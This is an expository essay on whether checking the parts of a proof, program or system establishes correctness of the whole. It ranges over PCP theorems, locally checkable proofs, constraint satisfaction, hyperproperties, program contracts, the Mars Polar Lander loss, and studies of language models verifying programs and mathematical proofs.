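A more elaborate certificate makes sampling work. This is the content of the PCP theorem, whose initials stand for "probabilistically checkable proofs". Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, showed that every problem in NP has a verifier that tosses coins to choose which parts of the proof to read. For a problem of size n, the number of tosses grows only like the logarithm of n, and the number of bits read from the proof stays the same however large n is. The verifier has two guarantees:

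- If the claim is true, there is a proof that it accepts with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, it rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2.

The theorem applies to mathematics because "this statement has a formal proof of at most so many symbols" is an NP claim. The number of possible outcomes of the coin tosses is only a fixed power of n, so one could list every check the verifier might make. If the claim is false, at least half of those checks fail whatever the author writes, whereas in a tableau only one check might fail.

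Twenty runs with fresh coin tosses reduce the chance of accepting a false claim from 1/2 to less than one in a million, and read only twenty times the constant number of bits. The probabilities can be multiplied here, unlike with a panel of similar language models, because the runs differ only in their coin tosses, which are independent. The author must commit to the proof before the tosses, because if she knew which bits the verifier was going to read, she could make just those bits pass the check.

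Rewriting a proof can spread one mistake over half the checks, and a simple code shows how. The code takes a string of bits and records, for every possible set of positions, whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For a string of three bits, the record has eight entries, one for each set. Changing one bit of the string changes the entry for every set that includes it, which is half of them. In fact, the records of any two different strings disagree in exactly half their entries, so checking one entry at random tells the strings apart half the time.

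The verifier must also check whether the record was made honestly. It can pick two sets at random and read their entries, along with the entry for the set of positions that belong to exactly one of them. If the first two entries are the same, the third must be "even", and if they differ, it must be "odd". A record that differs from every honest one in a large share of its entries often fails this test. A full construction needs further tests to confirm that the encoded string obeys the rules of the original computation.

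This code is too long for general use, since encoding 50 bits takes more than a thousand trillion entries. Practical constructions apply it only to small pieces and encode the rest more compactly. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) describes how the proofs have become shorter. In the original theorem, the length of the rewritten proof was a fixed power of n. In 2007 Irit Dinur reduced this to n times a power of log n, with checks that read only two symbols, but a false claim could still pass nearly all of them. The standard way to make each check stricter is to bundle t checks into one, which raises the length to the power t, so bundling two would turn a million entries into a trillion.

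Bafna and colleagues avoid that drawback. For any error probability you choose, however small, they get a length of at most n(log n)^C, and a check that reads two symbols accepts a false claim with at most that probability. The exponent C and the size of the alphabet the symbols come from both depend on the probability chosen. With n at a million and logarithms to base 2, C = 3 would multiply the length by about 8,000, and C = 10 by about ten trillion.

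Even with the PCP theorem, the verifier must still read the claim itself, and someone must have a complete, detailed proof to rewrite. The rewriting also gives up one of the main benefits of checking in pieces, which is finding the fault. A wrong entry in a tableau shows where the computation went wrong, whereas a failed PCP check shows only that the proof is incorrect. The encoding spreads a mistake over the whole text, so the location of the failed check is little help in finding the step to repair.

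### When nobody sees the whole network

The verifier in the PCP theorem can read only a limited amount, but it can read from anywhere in the proof. In the graph model from the first section, the verifier at each point can read only what lies within a fixed distance. Göös and Suomela (2016), in *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, ask how long the certificates must be under this restriction. Their model is a network of computers, or *nodes*, each with its own identity number and a label that serves as its share of the proof. If the claim is true, some set of labels must make every node accept, and if it is false, at least one node must reject, whatever the labels are.

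A network is *two-colourable* if we can paint every node red or blue so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. A ring of 100 nodes is two-colourable because the colours can alternate, but a ring of 101 is not. Without labels, no local check can tell the two rings apart. Some node would have to reject in the ring of 101, but it can read only a short chain of nodes, and the same chain could be part of a ring of 100.

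One bit per node is enough to check that a network is two-colourable. The bit gives the node's colour, and each node checks that all its neighbours have the other colour. If the network is not two-colourable, every assignment of bits leaves some link with the same colour at both ends, and the nodes at those ends reject.

Certifying that a network is *not* two-colourable takes more evidence. Such a network always contains a closed loop with an odd number of nodes. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses a list of the loop's links as the certificate, which is enough for a checker who can read the whole list. But no node in the network can do that, and a node far from the loop cannot detect whether the loop exists.

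Göös and Suomela therefore pick one node on the loop as the *root*. Every label contains the root's identity number and the node's distance from it. Each node checks that its neighbours' labels give the same root and that one neighbour is a step closer to it. Moving repeatedly to a closer neighbour must end at distance zero, so the root exists. Arrows pointing towards the root would not be enough without the distances, since they could run in a circle. The distances prevent this, just as numbering the lines of a formal proof prevents circular citations. The labels on the loop also contain a running count, so the root can check that the loop returns to it after an odd number of steps. Identity numbers, distances and counts each need about log n bits in a network of n nodes.

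Göös and Suomela prove that much shorter labels cannot work. They start by supposing that such labels do work for every ring with an odd number n of nodes. They then build many of these rings, each by joining a left half from one collection to a right half from another, with no identity number used twice. Short labels can form only a few patterns near a join, so for large enough n there must be two left halves, A and A′, and two right halves, B and B′, whose labels near the join are the same in all four pairings.

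Cutting the rings AB and A′B′ at that join and gluing them crosswise gives one ring of 2n nodes. Near the new joins, each node's surroundings match those in the ring AB′ or A′B, where it accepted, and the other nodes' surroundings are unchanged. Every node therefore accepts the claim that the big ring is not two-colourable, which is false because 2n is even.

*Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) applies the same kind of gluing to the question of whether a network stays connected after any k − 1 of its nodes or links fail. For k of 3 or more, the labels need at least on the order of (log n)/k bits.

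Other properties need far longer labels. The sizes below are for connected networks, and the last column ignores constant factors.

| Property | Bits per node | With 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has an even number of links | None | 0 |
| Two-colourable | 1 | 1 |
| Three-colourable | 2 | 2 |
| Not two-colourable | About log n | 10 |
| Not three-colourable | At least about n²/log n | 100,000 |
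| Symmetric (swapping some nodes around leaves the same pattern of links) | About n² | 1,000,000 |
| Any property at all | At most about n² | 1,000,000 |

A valid three-colouring of a network serves as its own proof and takes only two bits per node, but proving that no such colouring exists takes nearly as many bits as any property ever needs. For a network of 1,000 nodes, it means showing that all 3^1000 ways of colouring the nodes fail. Göös and Suomela put no limit on how long each node may compute, so the proof has to be long only because each node can read so little. *Reductions in local certification* (2025) extends the lower bound, on the order of n²/log n bits per node in a network of n nodes, from three colours to every larger fixed number.

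The method in the bottom row of the table lets nodes check any claim about the network without looking beyond their neighbours, but it does not divide the work. Every label contains a map of the entire network. Each node confirms that its own links are on the map and that its neighbours have the same map, and then judges the whole map by itself. Adding evidence divides the work only if the evidence each checker reads is much smaller than the thing it certifies.

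### Where there is nothing to transcribe

Checking a claim against the whole map also requires a way to decide whether the claim is true of that map. In the earlier conference version, *Locally Checkable Proofs* (2011), the n² bound covers only computable properties, those that some program can decide. The 2016 version drops this condition by allowing a node's verdict to be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could calculate. In practice, the check can still be run only for computable properties.

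A certificate can sometimes make a claim checkable even when no procedure can decide every claim of that kind. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But if someone states how many steps a program takes, a checker can run it for that many steps and see whether it stops, as Namjoshi and Zuck point out. Programs that run forever have no such certificate in general. If they did, we could decide whether any program stops by trying running times and certificates in turn until one worked, and no procedure can decide that for every program.

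McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can be made to supply a certificate with its output, with running time growing by at most a constant factor. Their proof assumes that someone already has a formal proof that the program is correct, and they admit that the construction is artificial. A formal proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open question how to certify machine-learning models for tasks where that statement is imprecise or incomplete.

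Adding evidence does not make the claim that an essay is good checkable in pieces. A language model could grade the essay and supply the full transcript of its calculation, and local checks of that transcript could establish with near certainty that the model's grade was 8 out of 10. They would not establish that the essay is good, because no agreed procedure defines "good" for essays, so there is no transcript of such a procedure to check.

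## When can every part pass and the whole still fail?

Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and we add them modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Here are three equations:

- x + y = 0
- y + z = 0
- x + z = 1

Two such numbers add up to 0 if they are equal and to 1 if they differ, so the equations require x to equal y, y to equal z, and x to differ from z. Any two of the equations can be solved together. Setting all three numbers to 0 satisfies the first two, changing only x to 1 satisfies the last two, and changing only z to 1 satisfies the first and third. All three equations together have no solution, because adding them up counts each number twice, so the left sides total 0 while the right sides total 1.

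If someone supplies values for x, y and z (a certificate), we can check the equations one by one, and the solution is right if every check passes. Without a certificate, we have to determine whether any values satisfy all the equations. Here each pair of equations has a solution, but the pairwise checks don't require the pairs to share a solution.

### When passing small facts along is enough

In a *constraint satisfaction problem*, such as a timetable or a sudoku, you look for values for a set of unknowns that meet a list of constraints, each involving only a few of the unknowns. Dawar's lecture notes in *Logic and Complexity* describe a standard local method for testing whether a solution exists. You choose a number k and list every way of giving values to k of the unknowns without breaking a constraint among them. Then you test each entry by dropping any one of its unknowns and bringing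 in any other. If no entry on the list covers the new unknown and agrees with the values you kept, you cross out the entry you were testing. You repeat this until you can't cross out any more entries. If the list is empty, the problem has no solution, but if entries remain, it may or may not have one.

For the three equations, k = 2 gives a list of six entries, such as "x = 0, y = 0" and "x = 0, z = 1". The method removes none of them, because whichever number you drop from an entry, the list has a suitable replacement. It therefore wrongly accepts the equations. With k = 3, the list is empty from the start.

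Longer chains don't need a larger k. Suppose each of a hundred numbers in a row must equal the next, and the last must differ from the first. Any 99 of these 100 constraints can be satisfied together. But equality is transitive, so the method can derive that the first number equals the third, then the fourth, and so on up to the hundredth, which contradicts the last constraint. Each step uses only three numbers and produces one fact about two of them.

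Equations with three unknowns each behave differently:

- a + b + c = 0
- a + d + e = 0
- b + d + f = 0
- c + e + f = 1

Every unknown again appears twice, so the four equations add up to 0 = 1, yet any three of them have a solution. Adding the first two cancels a and leaves b + c + d + e = 0. A method with k = 3 cannot record this equation because it involves four unknowns, so it accepts the system. A larger k would catch this system, but for any fixed k, some bigger system of the same kind still passes.

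Linear equations are the only obstacle. Kozik (2018), in *Solving CSPs using weak local consistency*, recounts that Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi proposed this, and that Andrei Bulatov and the team of Libor Barto and Kozik proved it independently in 2009. Spiegel (2023), in *Constraint Satisfaction Problems Solvable by Local Consistency Methods*, states the theorem for a finite set of values and a fixed menu of constraint types. Some fixed k settles every problem built from that menu, unless the constraints can simulate linear equations modulo a prime. The menu in the opening example, "equal" and "different", is too weak to simulate them, which is why checking three numbers at a time was enough.

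For a given menu, either tiny checks are enough or the checks have to take in a substantial share of the whole problem. The textbook *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) shows that if any fixed size works, it is enough to keep facts about pairs while looking at three unknowns at a time, or at as many as the largest constraint involves if that is more. According to *Promise Constraint Satisfaction and Width* (2021), letting k grow with the problem doesn't help if k grows more slowly than the number of unknowns.

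This limits local checking but doesn't make the equations hard to solve. The elimination method taught in schools solves thousands of them quickly because its intermediate equations can be any length.

### What one run cannot show

Suppose two programs each receive a secret number and print a public one. Program A always prints 3, and program B prints the remainder when the secret is divided by 4. If the secret is 7, both print 3, and someone who watches only those runs can't tell that B leaks information.

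Checking more runs one at a time doesn't help, because any run, whatever its secret and output, could have come from a harmless program that always prints that output. A check that reads one run and never rejects a harmless program must therefore pass every possible run, including all of B's.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in their paper *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program has the property if each of its runs is in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted *collections* of runs, so whether a program has it depends on all the program's runs together.

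Two runs are enough to expose a secrecy fault. Program B, for example, prints 3 when the secret is 7 and 2 when it is 6. We can therefore check secrecy by requiring that any two runs with the same public inputs give the same public outputs. For each public input, a thousand possible secrets make 499,500 pairs of runs, but "gives the same output as" is transitive, so it is enough to compare one run with each of the other 999.

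Checking pairs also allows something like the line-by-line check of a proof. The checker runs two copies of the program side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and confirms after each line that the public variables in the two copies agree. Adding one public number to another preserves this agreement, but adding the secret to a public number may break it. The method works well as long as both copies go through the same lines. If the program sets x to 1 when the secret is above 5 and also sets x to 1 when it isn't, the copies can take different branches. A simple checker then can't pair up their steps and raises an alarm, even though x reveals nothing about the secret.

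For some hyperproperties, it takes many more runs to show a violation. A program allowed to leak at most ten bits of its secret can have up to 1,024 different outputs for the same public input, so showing a breach takes at least 1,025 runs. No fixed number of runs can show that a program exceeds a limit on average response time, because other, faster runs might bring the average back under the limit.

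### How engineers make the parts add up

Most large programs consist of functions that call one another, and programmers can check the functions separately if each has a *contract*. The *precondition* is what must be true when the function starts, and the *postcondition* is what will then be true when it finishes. *FM-Agent* (2026) illustrates the standard notation with {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1}, which means that if x is above 0 before the command, y will be above 1 after it. Whoever checks a function may assume its precondition and must show that its postcondition follows. Whoever checks a caller must show that the precondition holds at the call and may then assume the postcondition, so neither needs to read the other's code.

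A loop needs a contract between one round and the next, known as a *loop invariant*. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds up the numbers from 1 to n by starting with i = 0 and s = 0, then repeatedly raising i by 1 and adding the new i to s, for as long as i is below n. The invariant is that s equals i(i + 1)/2 and that i lies between 0 and n. Three local checks cover any number of rounds:

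- At the start, i and s are both 0, and 0 × 1/2 = 0.
- If the invariant holds before a round, it holds after it, because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
- The loop stops when i is no longer below n. Since i can't exceed n either, i = n, and so s = n(n + 1)/2.

Without the clause that i never exceeds n, the last check would fail, although the program would be just as correct.

An invariant can also be true throughout a program's run and still be too weak to prove by induction. In the same program, s is never negative, but that alone doesn't guarantee that s will stay nonnegative after the next round, because it doesn't rule out i = −5. We also have to prove that i is never negative. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, look for such gaps automatically before attempting a proof. Their tool takes a state from a real run, alters it while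 keeping the proposed invariant true, and executes the next step to check whether the result breaks the condition that step should establish.

Hardware engineers use *assume-guarantee* contracts, in which each block of a circuit guarantees that it works correctly as long as the other blocks do. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, warns users of commercial tools that these contracts can be circular, like two lemmas that each cite the other. If each of two blocks guarantees correct signals only when the other's are correct, both can send wrong signals without breaking their contracts. The remedy is again an order, this time set by the clock. Each block must send a correct signal at every tick, provided the other sent correct ones at all *earlier* ticks.

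A contract also has to limit side effects. *VERDICT* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps two entries of an array. Its precondition is that the program may write to both entries, and its postcondition is that their contents have been swapped. A third clause, the *frame condition*, requires everything else to stay the same. Without it, a function that swapped the two entries and erased the rest of the array would meet the contract.

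Writing out everything that a command leaves unchanged is impractical in a large program. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids this with its *frame rule*. From {P} C {Q}, the rule lets us conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, so someone can check C without knowing about R. The star means that the two statements describe *separate* parts of memory. An ordinary "and" would not be enough. Suppose a command changes the cell at address p from 3 to 4, and we also know that the cell at address q contains 3 beforehand. If p and q are the same address, q's cell now contains 4. The star excludes that case, so whatever R states about the other cells remains true. The rule is sound because P must cover all the existing memory that the command touches, and the command may not reassign any variable that R uses.

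### Two correct functions

This example extends one from *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A program adds up the digits of a whole number, then takes a square root, rounded down.

| Function | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| digitSum(n) | None | The result differs from n by a multiple of 9 |
| root(m) | m is at least 0 | The result is the largest whole number whose square is at most m |

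The contract for digitSum requires its result to differ from its input by a multiple of 9. The function repeatedly divides by 10 and adds up the remainders, so given 12 it returns 3. In C and Java, remainders of negative numbers are negative, so given −12 it adds −2 and −1 and returns −3, which also meets the contract. Both digitSum and root are correct for every input their contracts allow. But root(digitSum(−12)) passes −3 to root, whose contract doesn't allow it, so the program fails.

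The first contract does not state that the result is at least 0, which the second function needs. A verifier that compares the two contracts will therefore reject the program. It would do so even if the program only ever received positive numbers, in which case the rejection would be a false alarm. The fix is to give digitSum the precondition that n is at least 0 and the postcondition that the result is at least 0. Whoever supplies n must then ensure that it meets the precondition.

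The verifier catches the gap because one side wrote down what it needed. When nobody does, every proof can succeed and the program can still be useless. For 127 of the 200 easy and medium competition problems, Breen and colleagues' system wrote a program and proved that it met its contract. When Breen and colleagues translated these programs into Python and ran them under the original competition rules, only 38 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory rather than giving a wrong answer, partly because of the translation and partly because the contracts set no limit on either.

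### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. A review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in March 2000 that the most probable cause was that the engines had shut down too early. The board could not be certain because the spacecraft had sent no data during its descent.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The legs unfolded while the craft was still hanging from its parachute, and tests had shown that the jolt could produce a brief false touchdown signal. The software read the sensors a hundred times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. The board considered it almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false signal long enough to count. The software stored that result. At a height of 40 metres, when the software began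 to act on the touchdown signals, it would have read the stored one and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

The legs unfolded correctly, and the engines would have stopped on command. Whether the software passed depends on which document is used to judge it. A system-level requirement prohibited using touchdown data until the craft was near the ground. The more detailed software requirements didn't describe the false signals this rule was meant to guard against. The programmers made the software wait before acting on the data but didn't make it discard what it had already recorded. The board considered this a faulty implementation of the intended rule, while Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, says the software did what its specification required.

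In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson uses the lander's loss to argue that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. Examining a valve can't show whether a chemical plant is safe, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve connects to and what happens when it opens or closes. Making each part more reliable doesn't necessarily help, since more reliable software would still have shut down the lander's engines.

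ACCU's *Local Reasoning Can Help Prove Correctness* appears to contradict Leveson by claiming that combining two safe components gives a safe whole, while combining two correct ones may not give a correct whole. The disagreement is largely over what "safe" means. In programming, it commonly means that code never does something undefined, such as reading memory it doesn't own. If no part ever does that, the whole doesn't either. Leveson uses "safe" to mean that nobody gets hurt and nothing valuable is lost, which depends on how the parts affect each other and the world.

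### Would a better interface have caught it?

An engineer who believes in contracts can reply that the lander's parts did not really pass, because their interface was incomplete. If the contract for the legs had included "unfolding may produce a false touchdown signal", and the contract for the software had included "every touchdown signal comes from the ground", anyone comparing the two would have seen the conflict without knowing anything else about the spacecraft.

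The reply is right about this fault. The engineers knew about the false signals from their own tests but failed to carry that knowledge from one document to another. Better interfaces are meant to prevent this.

It is less clear how they could have known in advance which lines to write. The frame rule works because a programming language can prevent a command from touching any memory it hasn't declared. Nothing similar limits the effects of a landing leg, which can shake, heat, block or electrically disturb anything near it. A complete interface would have to list every effect of every part on every other part, and nearly all of the entries would be irrelevant. To find the few that matter, someone has to start from a disaster, such as the engines stopping in mid-air, and work backwards to the parts that could cause it. Leveson recommends this kind of analysis, which requires looking at the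 whole system.

Programmers can partly automate the same approach. *ConVer* (Pirzada, 2026) starts from a property that the whole program should have and uses a language model to derive a contract for each function. The tool then alternates between checking whether the contracts imply the property and whether the functions meet the contracts, and revises the contracts when a check fails. It verified 82–96% of 45 simple C programs, depending on the language model, but only 33–50% of six programs that read security certificates. The tool also needs someone to state the top-level property in a formal language. For the lander, that would have meant defining in symbols what counts as being on the ground.

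A test of the whole could also have revealed the fault, even if no one had anticipated it. The team did test the unfolding of the legs together with the rest of the system, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so no false signal appeared. After fixing the wiring, they repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the unfolding. They treated the two as separate parts that had each passed.

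### Language models that verify programs in parts

Language models have become good at the local part of verification. DafnyBench, a standard test, gives a model a program with its contracts but without the hints the verifier needs inside each function, such as loop invariants, and asks the model to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single model in a later one. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by letting the model revise its work using the verifier's error messages.

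Writing the contracts has proved much harder. In the 2026 version of their study, Xu and colleagues gave models programs of two to five functions and asked them to write the missing contracts so that the verifier would accept the whole program. On the 300 programs where each function passes its result to the next, the best model succeeded 2% of the time with eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. On earlier tests with single functions, the figure was above 58%. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause and attributed 39% to contracts that were adequate for one function but too weak for the next, as in the digit-sum example.

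That version also concluded that current models have a fundamental architectural limit, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Xu and colleagues chose complicated functions, so their programs differ from the single-function tests in more than the number of functions. The models in the 2025 version date from 2024 and 2025, and giving a model more attempts is different from letting it read the verifier's error messages and try again. But models also did worse on harder code in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which used a verifier based on separation logic and models of similar age. They succeeded on about 51% of the simpler functions and about 12% of those with loops or with several processes running at once.

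Large proofs also have to be divided into lemmas. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight real systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, and let the models run the verifier any number of times. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them. Human experts had used lemmas in 460 of the tasks, and the models normally received the statements of those lemmas without their proofs. When Yang and colleagues removed the statements too, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. In the most difficult system, where the human proofs used long chains of lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved only 41%, at an average cost of $96 per task.

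So the stronger model could usually find its own way of dividing a proof, though with a drawback. The experiment didn't test whether the model could divide the system, because people had already written a contract for every function. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that models are good at breaking a whole project's goal into the right contracts. They also found that the models had trouble with invariants that must be strengthened before holding at one step guarantees that they hold at the next.

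Later models have gone further with human help. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, with 2,351 lemmas in all. A person approved each algorithm's overall contract before the proof began, and software prevented the model from changing it. They also encountered a harmless version of this section's problem. Sometimes every claim in a file passed when checked alone, but the file as a whole failed because too many facts were in view and the verifier ran out of time or memory. Stricter interfaces helped. In one algorithm, a method timed out 36 times when some of the definitions behind its lemmas were visible to the verifier. After Wesselink and colleagues hid all the definitions and left only the lemmas' statements, it didn't time out at all.

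In all of these studies, a formal verifier does the final check, so a bad contract written by a model leads to a rejection or a proof of the wrong thing, but never to an invalid proof that passes (bugs in the verifier aside). *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes a system without that safeguard. A language model writes the contracts in ordinary English, for example that a function's caller must not already have released a certain piece of memory. The model starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards, judging each function from its own code and the contracts of the functions it calls. Li and Song compared this with giving the same model the whole program at once, using programs that test for errors such as reading outside an array. Each cell below gives the whole-program count first and the piecewise count second.

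| Programs | Model | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tests (Juliet) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 → 96 | 0 → 0 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 63 → 137 | 44 → 31 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 307 → 183 | 4 → 25 |
| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 110 → 206 | 13 → 6 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 42 → 139 | 130 → 57 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 176 → 177 | 26 → 65 |
| Control flow | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
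| | Qwen3.5-27B | 1 → 1 | 44 → 9 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7 → 4 | 35 → 23 |

On the synthetic tests, working in pieces cut Sonnet's false alarms by more than a third without making it miss more errors. The same change made Gemini miss 25 errors instead of 4. On the data structures, Sonnet's false alarms nearly doubled. The gains were clearest on the control-flow programs, many of which come from real software. All three models missed fewer errors there, and their false alarms hardly changed. However, this group has only about 108 programs.

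Li and Song emphasize that checking programs in pieces rather than whole reduced missed errors from 301 to 216. But false alarms in the same table rose from 863 to 948, so the total number of wrong verdicts stayed at 1,164. The change is useful to someone hunting for security holes, and the competition that supplied the programs penalizes a missed error twice as heavily as a false alarm. However, the results don't show that the models judged more accurately overall. They are also preliminary. The table's caption still describes the synthetic tests as unfinished, although the table includes numbers for them.

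Li and Song point out that if a summary leaves out a condition or states one too broadly, every function further up the call chain inherits the mistake. A formal verifier would stop at the first function that failed to meet its contract. A language model reading a faulty contract in English may accept it, though a model that sees the whole program can at least compare the contract with the original code.

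## Are written proofs judged better step by step or as a whole?

Most mathematical proofs are never checked by a proof assistant's kernel. Mathematicians write them in ordinary language for readers who can fill in the routine steps and who must decide whether the proof is right.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes on his blog between local errors in proofs, which are invalid steps, and global errors, which belong to the argument as a whole. The sign of a global error is that the same argument would also prove something known to be false.

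Suppose someone offers a proof of the true statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If the proof never uses the fact that the numbers are whole, it would also show that no positive real numbers satisfy the equation. But x = 1, y = 1 and z = ∛2 do, so the proof must be wrong. A reader can know this without finding the mistake.

Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so a patient reader will usually find a bad line in a written proof that reaches one. But Tao describes two errors that aren't in any single step: circularity, as when two lemmas each cite the other, and using a term in two senses. For example, section 2 of a paper might prove that every "small" set has some property, where "small" means having finitely many members. Section 5 might then apply this result to a set that is "small" only because it has zero length on the number line.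 Someone who checked either section alone would find nothing wrong. A proof assistant blocks both errors, but a written proof has no such safeguard.

Tao observes that global errors are quicker to find than local ones but harder to repair. Trying an argument on a case where its conclusion is false can take minutes, while reading every line can take weeks. But an author can often replace a bad line, whereas an argument that would also prove something false needs a new idea. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) follows several flawed proofs that mathematicians were able to correct because the plan behind them was robust enough.

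A local error can also invalidate a whole proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* quotes notes that authors attached to revised papers. In one case, the author corrected a miscalculation in a lemma and the main results stood. In another, a wrong claim in the proof of one lemma undermined the main result, and the author no longer knew whether that result was true.

### How referees read

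For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected more than 100 referee reports. Many interviewees began by saying that they would not read a paper line by line. One said that someone who does "won't see the woods for the trees". Referees look first for the overall structure of the argument. They may never check the steps they could carry out themselves, and they spend their time on the pivotal steps and on anything that looks suspicious. They also read well-known authors less closely, at least on topics where those authors have a good record.

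A referee who skips a lemma's proof because she can see how to prove the lemma herself has confirmed the lemma but not the written proof, so a true lemma with a faulty proof will pass. This does little harm if the question is whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to someone grading a student or training a model to reason correctly.

According to Greiffenhagen, referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a passage they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap. The author usually can, but sometimes withdraws the paper after trying. Refereeing a paper typically takes eight to ten hours, and most journals ask for only one report because a second would repeat so much work.

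Interviews can't measure how many errors get past this process, but Lamport (2019) gives one small count in *Errors in Proofs*. George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers unusually carefully, reviewed 84 published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. Lamport went through the reviews and judged that 28 of them reported an error. In 11 of those 28 papers a stated result was incorrect, and in the other 17 only a proof was wrong. At least two of the incorrect results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors, so even a perfect line-by-line check of their own proofs would not have been enough. Lamport warns that the count covers one reviewer and one field, and that telling an error from a typo takes judgment.

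This way of reading relies on the expertise of a referee who has worked on the problem and knows where the difficulty has to be. A developer with a language model can instead check every part of a proof, but first has to decide what text to give the model for each check.

### From prose to modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, by a team at Stanford University, presents a method that keeps a proof in ordinary language but gives it the layout of a formal proof.

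First, a language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. A dependency graph records which modules use other modules' conclusions. The graph must not contain a loop, so a circular argument has no valid graph. A second diagram records which modules inherit assumptions from other modules, so that an assumption such as "in this section, let S be a vector space" has to appear only once. The model is instructed not to repair the proof and to give each variable a single meaning within a statement. In further calls, the model compares each module with the original proof and rewrites any module that changes the argument.

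Next, the model checks each module in a separate call. The call includes the module's premises, conclusion and proof, plus the premises and conclusions of any modules the proof uses, but not their proofs. The model assumes those other modules are correct and checks whether the proof establishes the conclusion. It also checks that the proof satisfies another module's premises before using that module's conclusion, much as a program has to satisfy a function's precondition before calling it.

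The third stage is calibration. The module checks report typos as well as fatal gaps, so another call takes all the reports and a description of how strict to be, and gives the verdict. The team runs the whole procedure several times and pools the flags.

The main reason to expect this to work is that language models tend to perform worse on longer texts. If no module contains more than L characters and none inherits assumptions through more than D levels, each check covers at most about L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules there are. This assumes that somebody has already divided the proof well, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. In the team's tests on competition problems, though, longer proofs did not have longer modules.

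### Three tests of the modules

The team compared the modular method with the usual one, in which the same model reads the whole proof and lists its errors.

Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems at the level of mathematical olympiads and the Putnam competition. Each of the 1,860 steps in these solutions is labeled right or wrong. After eight runs, both methods had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. When judging whole proofs, the modular method caught many more of the flawed ones, but its rejections were not consistently more reliable.

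The second test used 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. The modular method did better at every number of runs, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Both flagged several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of those flags may be correct, because the authors may not have noticed or disclosed every mistake.

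The third test came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no leading model could solve at the time, and experts referee AI systems' attempts. The team kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Of these, 13 were flawed, with 24 errors in total. A checker had to identify both where an error was and why it was wrong. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the usual method found 54%, and about three-quarters of each method's flags were correct. Further runs raised the modular method's share to 71% and barely changed the usual method's. With only 24 errors in the test, the single-run gap is about three errors.

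For First Proof, the team also added some checks that have little to do with splitting the proof. Both methods first had to confirm that the proof addressed the problem the mathematicians had set, since a proof of the wrong theorem can still be sound in every module. Both also had instructions to look for counterexamples, which is close to Tao's way of catching a global error.

The modular method takes more computation. It rewrote each Hard2Verify solution as about ten modules, so each run needed about ten checks in addition to the rewriting, while the usual method needed one check. Running the usual method more times would not obviously close the gap, because false alarms would accumulate too.

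### Making the model fill the gaps

Sun's step-level agent has the model write out the missing detail of each step. It sorts what the step relies on into three groups: statements from the proof itself, results from the literature, and routine background such as algebra. Each result from the literature needs a proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies. A step counts as verified once this expanded version is complete, and as flawed only if the agent identifies a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. Otherwise the step stays open. The agent rejects the proof if a flaw survives a second look, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress. It can therefore reject a proof because it couldn't fill a gap, even if it found no error.

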